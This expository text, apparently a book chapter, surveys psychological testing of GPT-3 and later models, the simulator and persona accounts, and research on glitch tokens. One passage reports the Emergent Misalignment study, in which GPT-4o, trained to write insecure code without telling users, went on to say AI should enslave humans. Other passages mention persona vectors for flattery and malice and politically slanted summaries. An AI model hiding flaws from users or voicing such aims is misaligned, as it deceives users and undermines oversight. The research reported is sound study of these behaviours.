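Psychologists already had tests for personality, moral outlook and the understanding of other people's beliefs, some of them decades old, so researchers didn't have to write their own questions as benchmark builders did. In 2022 and 2023, several groups gave such tests to GPT-3. A researcher puts the instructions and a question into a prompt, has the model continue the text, takes a number or word from the continuation, and applies the scoring key as if a person had answered. From the scores, researchers claim that GPT-3 is rather honest, leans conservative, or understands false beliefs about as well as a nine-year-old.

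### Why the tests work on people

A personality score is an average of the numbers a person ticks on a questionnaire, and it is meaningful because of what psychologists have learned about the people who take the test. People who agree that they enjoy parties usually also agree that they make friends easily, which suggests that one trait lies behind both answers. They give similar answers a few months later, and their scores partly predict what they do outside the test. Psychologists can also compare each person's score with thousands of others.

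None of this automatically applies to a language model. A person brings the same memories and character to question 40 as to question 1, but a model that receives each question in a new prompt has no access to its other answers. A person who agrees that they enjoy parties is usually thinking of parties they have been to, while a model's answer may reflect only what tends to follow such a question in text. The model's training data may also include the test, the scoring key and articles about how people usually do.

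Mistakes are also harder to interpret. In a well-known puzzle, a patch of lilies doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked how long it took to cover half the lake, many people say 24 days, but the answer is 47. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) mention in *Who is GPT-3?* that GPT-3 also answered 24. Psychologists take this mistake as a sign that a person relied on a quick intuition instead of calculating. GPT-3 may instead have learned the wrong answer from discussions of the puzzle, much as it had picked up the popular errors that TruthfulQA tests for.

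Researchers can check some of these assumptions for a given model by testing whether its answers are consistent with each other, stay the same when the questions are reworded, and predict its behavior in another task.

### A personality and a set of values

Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 two questionnaires. The first, HEXACO, measures six traits using 60 statements, such as "I sometimes feel that I am a worthless person", each rated from 1 to 5. The second, the Human Values Scale, has 21 short descriptions of people, each rated from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). Its scoring key converts these ratings into scores for ten values, with 6 as the highest. The researchers put each statement in a separate prompt and tested temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They collected 100 answers per statement at each temperature, except at 0, where they collected one. They call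 the model "DaVinci", though the 4,000-token limit they mention fits the tuned text-davinci-002 better than the base model.

GPT-3's average scores on the six HEXACO traits ranged from 3.05 for emotionality to 3.75 for honesty-humility, close to the averages for people. Miotto and colleagues interpreted this as a more or less average personality, but a tendency to agree mildly with every statement could also explain the scores. Many HEXACO statements are worded in reverse, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A respondent who mildly agreed with everything would get 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, and would average near 3 on any trait with equal numbers of both. When asked directly, GPT-3 gave an average age of 27.5 and said it was female two-thirds of the time. The average age fell from 33 at temperature 0 to under 26 at temperature 1.

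On the values questionnaire, GPT-3 scored high on almost every value, including ones that people rarely combine, such as tradition and stimulation. Miotto and colleagues then repeated the test with the earlier statements and GPT-3's answers to them included in each prompt, a change they call response memory.

| Value | Each statement alone | Earlier answers shown | People (global sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
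| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 | 4.96 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | 5.39 | 4.82 |
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 | 4.79 |
| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 | 4.63 |
| Hedonism | 5.17 | 4.01 | 3.64 |
| Achievement | 5.62 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 | 4.03 |
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 | 3.54 |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 | 4.37 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 | 4.19 |

Security dropped from one of GPT-3's highest values to one of its lowest, although the model and the statements were the same. The high scores in the first version may come from a tendency to answer "1". At temperature 0.1, six of the ten values had the maximum score with no variation, which can only happen if GPT-3 chose the first option every time for every statement behind them. When the prompt included the earlier answers, the profile looked more like one a person could have, and Miotto and colleagues prefer it for that reason. But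 a program that continues a half-completed questionnaire in the same vein would probably also produce a coherent profile.

In both versions, the correlations between values in GPT-3's answers were a poor match for those in people. In the human sample, people who value conformity also tend to value security (a correlation of 0.78). In GPT-3's separate answers, the correlation was 0.11. The design almost guaranteed a weak correlation, because the two answers came from unconnected requests rather than from a single respondent. With response memory, the correlations were stronger, but universalism and stimulation, which correlate at 0.28 in people, correlated at −0.94.

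Miotto and colleagues acknowledge that both questionnaires were plausibly in GPT-3's training data. New or reworded items would avoid this problem, but the research that validated the original items would not cover them.

### Moral foundations

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, went further in checking whether a questionnaire result holds outside the questionnaire. Their questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which describes a moral outlook by the weight it gives to five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. American liberals tend to put most weight on harm and fairness, while conservatives weight all five more evenly. The questionnaire has 30 scored questions, each rated from 0 to 5.

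They tested four versions of GPT-3 and a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, and asked every question 50 times at temperature 0. The repeats could differ because the prompt contained a worked example, "The sky is blue", whose rating changed from run to run. The most common answer counted. They then measured how far the model's five scores $m_f$ lay from a human group's average scores $h_f$:

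$$d=\sum_{f=1}^{5}|m_f-h_f|$$

Text-davinci-002 was at a distance of 1.23 from conservatives in an anonymous online sample, 1.48 from moderates and 4.03 from liberals. PaLM was closest to conservative South Korean students (0.90), followed by moderate students (0.93). Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have a slight conservative bias.

These distances can be explained without a bias. Conservatives in the human studies give the five concerns similar weight, so a model that gave similar ratings to every question would land near them without holding any conservative opinions. Text-davinci-002 distinguished the concerns somewhat, putting harm and fairness first and authority last, but it came close to the conservative group because its ratings were still fairly similar.

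To test whether the scores depended on context, the researchers placed one of 50 random dialogues from novels before the questionnaire. GPT-3's scores for fairness and loyalty barely changed, while those for harm and authority varied more. PaLM's scores were more stable than GPT-3's. This is evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, although a model with a fixed habit of answering would also produce stable scores.

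Direct instructions had a larger effect. Adding "You are politically liberal" to the prompt moved text-davinci-002 closer to human liberals, but adding "You are politically conservative" moved it further from human conservatives. That distance rose from 1.23 to 2.44, mostly because the model gave much less weight to fairness, which real conservatives value. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatives. The newer text-davinci-003 adapted less to such instructions, and its answers to five of the first ten questions did not vary at all, a lack of variety typical of tuned models.

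Finally, Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-3, in a role-played conversation, to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave $145 on average under the prompt "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", which had produced the highest loyalty score. It gave $88 under "You do not like to cause harm", $93 with no such prompt and $24 when prompted to be a conservative. They take this as a sign that questionnaire scores are related to behaviour in other tasks.

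The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the same sentence in the prompt changed both the questionnaire answers and the donation. Each change could follow from that sentence without either depending on a set of values. The results also conflict with the theory, as Abdulhai and colleagues point out. The theory treats loyalty and authority as conservative concerns, yet the prompts for them raised donations, and the conservative prompt cut donations by three quarters. A better test would leave the prompt unchanged and measure whether models with different default scores also donate different amounts.

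### Summaries with an accent

A model's values might show more clearly when nobody asks about them. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) had base GPT-3 summarise passages with an obvious moral or political stance. The researchers, who come from several countries, chose texts they knew well, including laws, speeches and philosophy. They used two of OpenAI's ready-made prompts, one ending in "tl;dr" and one asking for a summary a second grader could understand, with a temperature of about 0.5 and a limit of 250 output tokens.

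An Australian firearms law states that owning a gun is a privilege and that public safety comes first. GPT-3's summary warned of confiscation and the end of the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to have their representatives vote against the bill. GPT-3 also turned a passage from Angela Merkel's 2015 speech that defended admitting refugees into an argument for limiting immigration. One French summary of Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* called the text an incitement to rape. Summaries of a speech by Tarana Burke, founder of the #MeToo movement, kept its message, and those of a UNESCO text on AI and the climate were the most faithful.

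Johnson and colleagues compared the changed values with opinion surveys. In these surveys, for example, 28.3 per cent of Americans had carried a weapon for security, compared with 4.7 per cent of Australians. Many of the changes were towards majority opinion in the United States. They attribute this to training data that was 93 per cent English and largely American.

The distortions are real, and some are hard to explain as misreading, but it is less clear how often they occur. The 2022 version gives three to five runs per test and reports that almost every batch contained at least one altered summary, more often two or three. The published version, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), gives six runs for English texts and ten to twelve for others. It compares the method to beachcombing and presents the examples as illustrations,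 since even a rare distortion can matter in a widely used system. OpenAI was also changing the model without notice during the tests.

Some cases don't fit the American explanation well. GPT-3 failed just as badly on a speech by Malcolm X, an American, and repeatedly produced a line about Democrats and the Ku Klux Klan. The 2026 version proposes that texts drafted by international bodies resist distortion, but the 2022 version lists a United Nations convention on women's rights among the failures, with summaries that leaned against abortion. The prompt may also have contributed. "Tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") comes from internet forums, where the words after it are often the poster's own opinion, so a partisan comment is a plausible continuation.

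### Judging right and wrong

ETHICS, a 2021 dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tests moral judgements against an answer key. Its short commonsense items are mostly single sentences in the first person, which the model must label wrong or not wrong. For example, "I poured the hot coffee into the cup" is labelled not wrong, while visiting elderly relatives in a nursing home when ill with flu is labelled wrong. In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022), Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman tested GPT-3 on ETHICS with 32 labelled examples in the prompt.

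| Respondent | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3 with random labels on the examples | 80.3 |
| Largest GPT-3, older version | 85.8 |
| Largest GPT-3, version current in 2022 | 92.5 |
| Human crowdworkers | 93.7 |
| GPT-3 with examples chosen for similarity | 94.5 |

For the last score, a program picked examples that shared important words with the sentence in question, and sampled several predictions when GPT-3 was uncertain. The result exceeded the human score by 0.8 points, making it "super-human". But when Albrecht and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to explain their answers, 44 per cent of the supposed human errors rested on a different assumption about the situation, and another 11 per cent were accidental clicks. One worker marked it "not wrong" to hand a baby a rattlesnake, but explained that doing so was criminal. Past a certain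 point, a higher score reflects agreement with the dataset's unstated assumptions and accurate clicking.

The result with random labels is more informative about what GPT-3 had learned. If the model had learned the difference between right and wrong from its 32 examples, it should have scored near chance when those examples were labelled at random. It still scored 80.3 per cent, 5.5 points below the older large model and 12.2 below the current one.

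The same thing happens in many other tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, including base GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes to the examples had larger effects. In several of the setups, using sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 when a model had to produce the label itself. When the pairing of sentence and label was removed altogether, the models did about as poorly as with no examples. The examples had mostly helped by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the answer format.

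Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned the connection between inputs and labels in training, for instance that a favourable review goes with the word "positive". In Reynolds and McDonell's translation experiments, too, examples mainly served to identify a task that GPT-3 could already do. The prompt could not have taught GPT-3 the distinction between "wrong" and "not wrong", so the model must have already had something that lines up with those labels. This makes the 80.3 per cent fairly good behavioural evidence of a latent concept.

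Correct labels can still matter. Min and colleagues found that GPT-J's score on a dataset of financial phrases fell by nearly 14 points without them, and they cite later work in which systematically reversed labels substantially reduced performance. The drop on ETHICS was also larger than the drops they usually found, so GPT-3 probably got some information about that dataset's standards from the correct labels.

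GPT-3 may have answered the test questions without using a concept of wrongdoing. More than half of its errors were on sentences where no crowdworker disagreed with the answer key, such as one about packing clothes, gifts and a dog into a suitcase. Albrecht and colleagues also found that they could reverse its verdicts by rewording sentences. GPT-3 judged "I dumped the burning hot coffee into the cup" to be wrong, and it judged driving home drunk to be acceptable once the sentence added that the driver went "extremely slowly and carefully". Human judges confirmed that such changes preserved the correct verdict and most of the meaning. A model that reacts to harsh and gentle words would fail on these sentences but get most ordinary ones right, since people generally describe bad acts in harsh words. The researchers were looking for rewordings that would reverse the verdict, so we cannot infer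 from these examples how often GPT-3 would fail on sentences not designed to fool it.

### Theory of mind

The standard test of theory of mind in children is the false-belief task, which requires the child to separate what is true from what somebody thinks is true. In a version written for language models, a bag contains popcorn and no chocolate, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The researcher then has the model complete two sentences:

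1. Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ___. The right answer is "popcorn".
2. Before she opens it, Sam believes that the bag is full of ___. Here it is "chocolate".

A model that only tracks the facts gets the second sentence wrong. Swapping the two foods controls for a general preference for one of the words. In another common type of task, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model must predict where the owner will look for it.

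In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-3 models from before 2022 solved almost no theory-of-mind tasks, while text-davinci-002 solved 70 per cent and text-davinci-003 solved 93 per cent. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still lists the 93 per cent result as the level of a nine-year-old child.

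Ullman (2023) replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn despite the label, but text-davinci-003 still predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. It made the same kind of mistake when Sam could not read, when a friend had told her what was inside, and when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that researchers in this field should start out sceptical and give striking failures more weight than a high average. A child who understood why Sam is misled in the original story would be unlikely to think that a transparent bag would mislead her.

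Kosinski's revised version, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, used a much stricter test. He wrote 40 new tasks, each with a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true (because the container is open, for example), and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task. Text-davinci-003's score fell to 20 per cent. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds.

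These percentages understate how often the models were right on individual stories. If a model gets each story right independently with probability $p$, it gets all eight stories in a task right with probability $p^8$. A score of 20 per cent then corresponds to getting about 82 per cent of stories right, and a score of 75 per cent to about 96 per cent. Real errors cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the fall from 93 to 20 per cent comes partly from the scoring rule, as with the exact-match scores in the dispute over emergent abilities. The true-belief stories still make the later figure more convincing, because a model that always answers with the label would fail them.

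Kosinski and Ullman also disagree about what passing the tests would mean. Kosinski argues that either the tests measure theory of mind, and the models that pass have it, or they do not, and psychologists should reconsider what they have concluded about people. Ullman rejects this choice, arguing that a test can be valid for children, who have no other likely way of passing it, but invalid for a system that might have several other ways because it was trained on a huge amount of text.

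Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to test different explanations for the failures. They found that models often miss the ordinary inference that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. On this reading, the models had trouble working out what people can see in transparent containers, rather than reasoning about beliefs. But telling a model that Sam recognises the popcorn comes close to giving away the answer, so the improvement does not prove that the model could otherwise track her belief.

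Assessments remain divided. A 2024 comparison found GPT-4 at human level on false-belief tasks and above it in understanding irony, but *Understanding Large Language Models* warns that GPT-4's training data probably included tasks from earlier studies, and that models sometimes fail altered versions of second-order tasks, in which one person has a belief about another's belief. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* also reports lower accuracy on second-order tasks and cautions that structured tests may overstate how robust the models' social reasoning is. Most studies still rely on false-belief tests, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differing goals. Some researchers want a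 model to behave as people do, while others want it to reach its answers by similar computations. False-belief scores can provide evidence about a model's behavior but little about its computations.

### Whose answer is it?

An essay that janus published on LessWrong in September 2022, *Simulators*, contains an objection to the whole method. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a base model only for predicting the next token of its training text.
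2. People with very different knowledge, characters and opinions wrote that text. To predict it well, a model must infer from a passage what kind of writer or speaker produced it.
3. Text sampled from the model therefore shows how the writer or character implied by the prompt would go on. janus calls this character a simulacrum and the model a simulator.
4. The same model can produce characters who contradict one another, so their beliefs and aims are not the model's, just as the laws of physics do not have the aims of the creatures that obey them.

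If this is right, the question "Who is GPT-3?" has no answer. Miotto and colleagues measured the kind of character likely to fill in a questionnaire that begins the way theirs did. Abdulhai and colleagues got a different character by adding one sentence about politics.

Murray Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds give a more cautious account in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They propose describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can use ordinary words like "believes" for the part without applying them to the model. Often the part is not yet settled. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot announces that it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. A person would have one object in mind, but if the user resamples the chatbot's final reply, it may reveal a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier answers. In their description,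 the model maintains a range of possible characters, and each new piece of text narrows it. This fits the values questionnaire well, since prompts that included earlier answers narrowed the range to someone with a coherent outlook, while separate prompts left it wide open.

The simulator account is weak because it can explain almost any result by attributing correct answers to a knowledgeable character and wrong ones to an ignorant character. To be testable, it must predict which changes to the prompt will change the answer and which will not. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 was sometimes only averaging over remembered text, which could explain some of the same inconsistency without any character.

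The objection is also stronger for questionnaires about values than for tests of ability. A model can play a socialist or a libertarian equally well, so its answers about values reveal little about the model itself. But no character can reliably solve problems that the model cannot compute, so a model that passed every variation of the false-belief task would have some means of tracking beliefs, whichever character it was playing. A failure is weaker evidence, as with any other prompt, because the model may have an ability that the prompt doesn't elicit.

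Some properties might also belong to the model itself, whatever character it plays. One could look for them by giving many characters the same test and seeing what stays constant. The 50 dialogues from novels were a crude attempt at this, though they set a scene without telling GPT-3 who was answering.

Companies now tune a model to play one character most of the time, so the practical question for users is what that character is like, whatever lies behind it. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) develops janus's idea by proposing that a model learns to produce many characters in its initial training, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant.

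In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. This effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference presumably lies in what it implied about the character who wrote it.

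Researchers with access to hidden states can now study such characters without relying on their self-descriptions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues found directions in hidden states that correspond to traits such as flattery and malice. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and compared the hidden states. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Long conversations about the user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature tended to make a model less like the usual assistant by this measure. A questionnaire given in a new conversation may therefore not describe the character a model plays later in a long one.

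## Token embeddings and glitch tokens

GPT-2 and GPT-J were open models, so outsiders could study the vectors that represent tokens as well as the text the models generated. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying these vectors at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, when they found dozens of tokens that GPT-3 seemed unable to repeat. People soon called them glitch tokens, which LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* defines as tokens that cause anomalous output. The way OpenAI built its vocabulary explains most of the effect, but some of the meanings people found in the output are much harder to defend.

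### Working backwards from an answer

The project began as a search for prompts, modelled on a technique for image classifiers. A researcher starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the classifier's score for "goldfish". The result has scales and fins, though it doesn't look like a photograph of one fish. If it showed only water, the researcher would know that the classifier had learned to recognise the places where goldfish live.

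Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, adapted this to language models. They fixed a completion, such as " girl", and had a program search for the prompt that made it most likely. A pixel can change slightly but a token cannot, so the program adjusts the prompt's embeddings and keeps them close to those of real tokens. One standard way to write such a goal is to maximise

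$$\log p(\text{target}\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\min_w\lVert e_i-E_w\rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ are the vectors in the prompt, $E_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for straying from real tokens. AutoPrompt, the earlier method for cloze prompts, had swapped one real token at a time, while OptiPrompt had let the vectors go anywhere.

A prompt found this way shows that certain tokens make a particular completion more probable. Rumbelow and Watkins also took it to show what the model has learned about the target, which is a stronger claim. The program can exploit combinations that no person would write, as AutoPrompt did with "fireplacemade antique son alto".

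### Clusters and the centre of the vocabulary

The search depends on similar tokens having similar embeddings. To check this, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into groups with k-means clustering, which works as follows:

1. Choose a number of clusters, $k$, and place $k$ points at random among the embeddings.
2. Assign each token to the nearest point.
3. Move each point to the average position of its tokens. This average is the cluster's centroid.
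4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Many of the clusters contained tokens with related meanings, and different random starts produced much the same clusters. To see what the tokens in a cluster had in common, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centroid. They expected a typical member, but the same few strange strings came up for many clusters, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Usually, the string did not belong to the cluster whose centroid it was nearest to.

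They first guessed that these tokens had the shortest vectors, which was wrong. They then measured each token's distance from the centroid of the whole vocabulary:

$$\bar E=\frac{1}{50257}\sum_w E_w,\qquad d_w=\lVert E_w-\bar E\rVert$$

In GPT-J the average token is 1.00 from this centre, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from it.

Geometry explains why tokens near the centre of the vocabulary were among the closest to many cluster centroids. Suppose a cluster's centroid is 0.5 from the centre of the vocabulary and its members are each 1.0 from that centre. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the line from the centroid to a member is nearly at right angles to the line from the centroid to the centre, so by Pythagoras the member is about $\sqrt{1-0.25}=0.87$ from its own centroid. A token at the centre of the vocabulary is only 0.5 from that centroid, closer than the cluster's own members,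 although it may belong to another cluster whose centroid is nearer still. A reader pointed out that statisticians call this hubness.

A central position in embedding space does not define a glitch token. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) compared three open models. They also gave each model three examples of a string followed by its exact copy, then a new string to copy.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
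|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of all tokens from the centre | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Distance of " TheNitrome" | 1.54 | 3.32 | 0.06 |
| Glitch tokens copied (of 85) | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| English words copied (of 100) | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| Nonsense strings copied (of 100) | 89 | 94 | 100 |

In GPT-2 XL the glitch tokens are among the farthest from the centre, and that model copied the most of them. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that a central position makes a token harder to repeat, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this. A reader noted, for instance, that GPT-J uses separate vectors for reading and predicting a token, which could make it harder for the model to produce tokens that were rare in its training data. The models copied the nonsense strings easily, so the odd appearance of glitch tokens does not explain why they are hard to copy.

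### What GPT-3 did with the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't find out what the strings were, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each string. They used twelve slightly different wordings of the request, all at temperature 0.

| Type of reply | Token in the request | Output |
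|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Various | "I can't hear you." |
| Wrong word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Unrelated spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Refusal of permission | Various | "You are not authorized to access this information." |

Evasions such as "I can't hear you" are natural continuations if the model cannot interpret the token, because the prompt is then effectively a request to repeat something inaudible. The insults are harder to explain, but people quoted the funniest and most sinister of thousands of outputs. A more common oddity was " newcom", an ordinary token from the word "newcomer". Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that it appeared in roughly 15 per cent of the completions, but could not explain why.

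To find more glitch tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. A program removed those it repeated correctly, leaving a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy these out in lists of fifty, which reduced the number to 374. They judged 133 of them "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The second group are mostly fragments that seldom occur alone, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". Rumbelow and Watkins acknowledged that the boundary was fuzzy, so the count of 133 depends partly on their judgement.

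Some requests produced different outputs even at temperature 0, when two tokens were nearly tied. At one point in a completion that *' petertodd''s last stand* examines, "E" had a log-probability of −1.626 and "I" had −1.653, or 19.7 and 19.1 per cent. Tiny rounding errors can reverse such an order, which changes the rest of the text. Watkins also suggested that the program was sampling at a very low temperature. A commenter who had compared repeated requests disagreed, reporting that the program always chose the top token but that the probabilities changed slightly between requests. The commenter's explanation is better, because at a temperature close enough to 0 the second token would almost never be chosen, even with a gap of only 0.027.

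### A vocabulary from different text

OpenAI built GPT-2's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, before training the model, using a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the text used to build the vocabulary contained web material that OpenAI left out when it trained the models. A string could therefore have its own token but hardly ever appear in training.

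Training barely changes a glitch token's embedding and gives the model's layers little or no exposure to it. When a user types the token, the output therefore depends on what the embedding happens to resemble, which could explain replies like "dog" and "distribute".

ChatGPT's handling of "rawdownload" supports this explanation particularly well. It failed to repeat the string inside quotation marks but succeeded without them. The string is a single glitch token, 30905, after a quotation mark, but two common tokens, " raw" and "download", after a space. The letters are the same in both cases, so the tokenisation must cause the failure, unless the quotation marks themselves do. One reader suggested that they did, and Watkins replied that the tokeniser explanation held across many prompts.

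*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023) traced the strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and four others were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people take turns posting the next whole number. A chart of the most active counters repeated these names. Other strings came from the code behind online shops and from logs of games like Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program. Three Japanese tokens, built around the word for "thirty-one", probably came from an ice-cream company's promotion in Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game.

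Some of these attributions are guesses based on web searches, and a few strings remain unexplained. The link to Puzzle & Dragons has stronger evidence. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) reports that nostalgebraist found garbled files about the game in the public part of the text used to build the vocabulary.

Byte-pair encoding also explains why many glitch tokens are parts of longer ones. "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbered 40240, 40241 and 40242, so the shorter strings were steps towards the longest. The tokeniser keeps an intermediate token even if its string never occurs by itself, in which case the model never sees that token.

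### Absent from training, or only rare?

People disagreed about whether the tokens were absent from the models' training text. One commenter on "' petertodd''s last stand" presumed that OpenAI had removed the counting posts before it trained GPT-3, and that " SolidGoldMagikarp" therefore received no training. Another reader asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each token. For " gmaxwell", the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, it listed "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". A model that receives the name as a single token could hardly have learned this connection without seeing the token in training. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate", which are near-synonyms of "distribute" and unrelated to Reddit or counting.

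Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was severely under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three use the same tokeniser. They call a token "untrained" only if there is clear evidence that it never occurred in the training data, and "under-trained" otherwise. This distinction resolves much of the argument over whether glitch tokens were absent from the training data, since a token can cause trouble even if it did occur there.

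### Finding under-trained tokens automatically

Rumbelow and Watkins had needed thousands of requests and a good deal of judgement to compile their list. Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, replaced this with a procedure for any model whose weights are public:

1. Remove tokens that the tokeniser can never produce from text, and tokens that are only part of a character.
2. Rank the rest by how untrained their vectors look.
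3. Take the top 2 per cent and prompt the model to repeat each one, using prompts that make an ordinary token very likely. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 per cent in every prompt.

The ranking in step 2 depends on the model's design. At every training step, the model lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer. An unused token is never the right answer, so it only ever gets pushed down. The output vectors of unused tokens therefore come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, call the result $u$, and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

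$$C_i=1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A small distance suggests an under-trained token. If the model has separate input embeddings, the test is instead whether the token's input embedding is unusually short. An input embedding changes only when its token appears in training, except that weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks it towards zero.

They checked this on OLMo, an open model for which they could get counts of every token in the training data. The rankings closely followed the counts. They confirmed 191 tokens when they tested all 49,575 eligible ones, and 175 of those when they tested only the top 2 per cent, so the shortcut missed about one in twelve.

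The differences between models are also good evidence about the cause.

| Model | Source of its tokeniser | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Same data as the model | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset, has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different data, and it has many more. Larger vocabularies also increase the number of under-trained tokens. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed that 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens they tested were under-trained.

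Glitch tokens also appeared in models after GPT-3. On 14 February 2023 ChatGPT began to handle the known ones correctly, and people assumed that OpenAI had patched it. Watkins later thought it more likely that the company had switched to a model with a new tokeniser, which splits " petertodd" into ordinary pieces. One old glitch token, " davidjl", still caused errors in GPT-4. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, shows the model misreading it as "jndl" or "JDL", and suggests that it comes from davidjl123, who had 163,477 posts on r/counting. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also failed on many newer glitch tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted", and that GPT-4o had its own set, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. By January 2025 a LessWrong post had listed anomalous tokens in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models.

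### Using glitches as fingerprints

janus and John David Pressman, another writer on language models, saw a use for the errors. Their post of February 2023 has the title *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*. OpenAI did not always make clear which base model it had tuned to produce a given instruction-following model. Tuning data seldom contains glitch tokens, so tuning should leave much of a base model's odd behaviour towards them intact. If a tuned model makes the same unusual mistakes as one base model and not another, it probably descends from the first.

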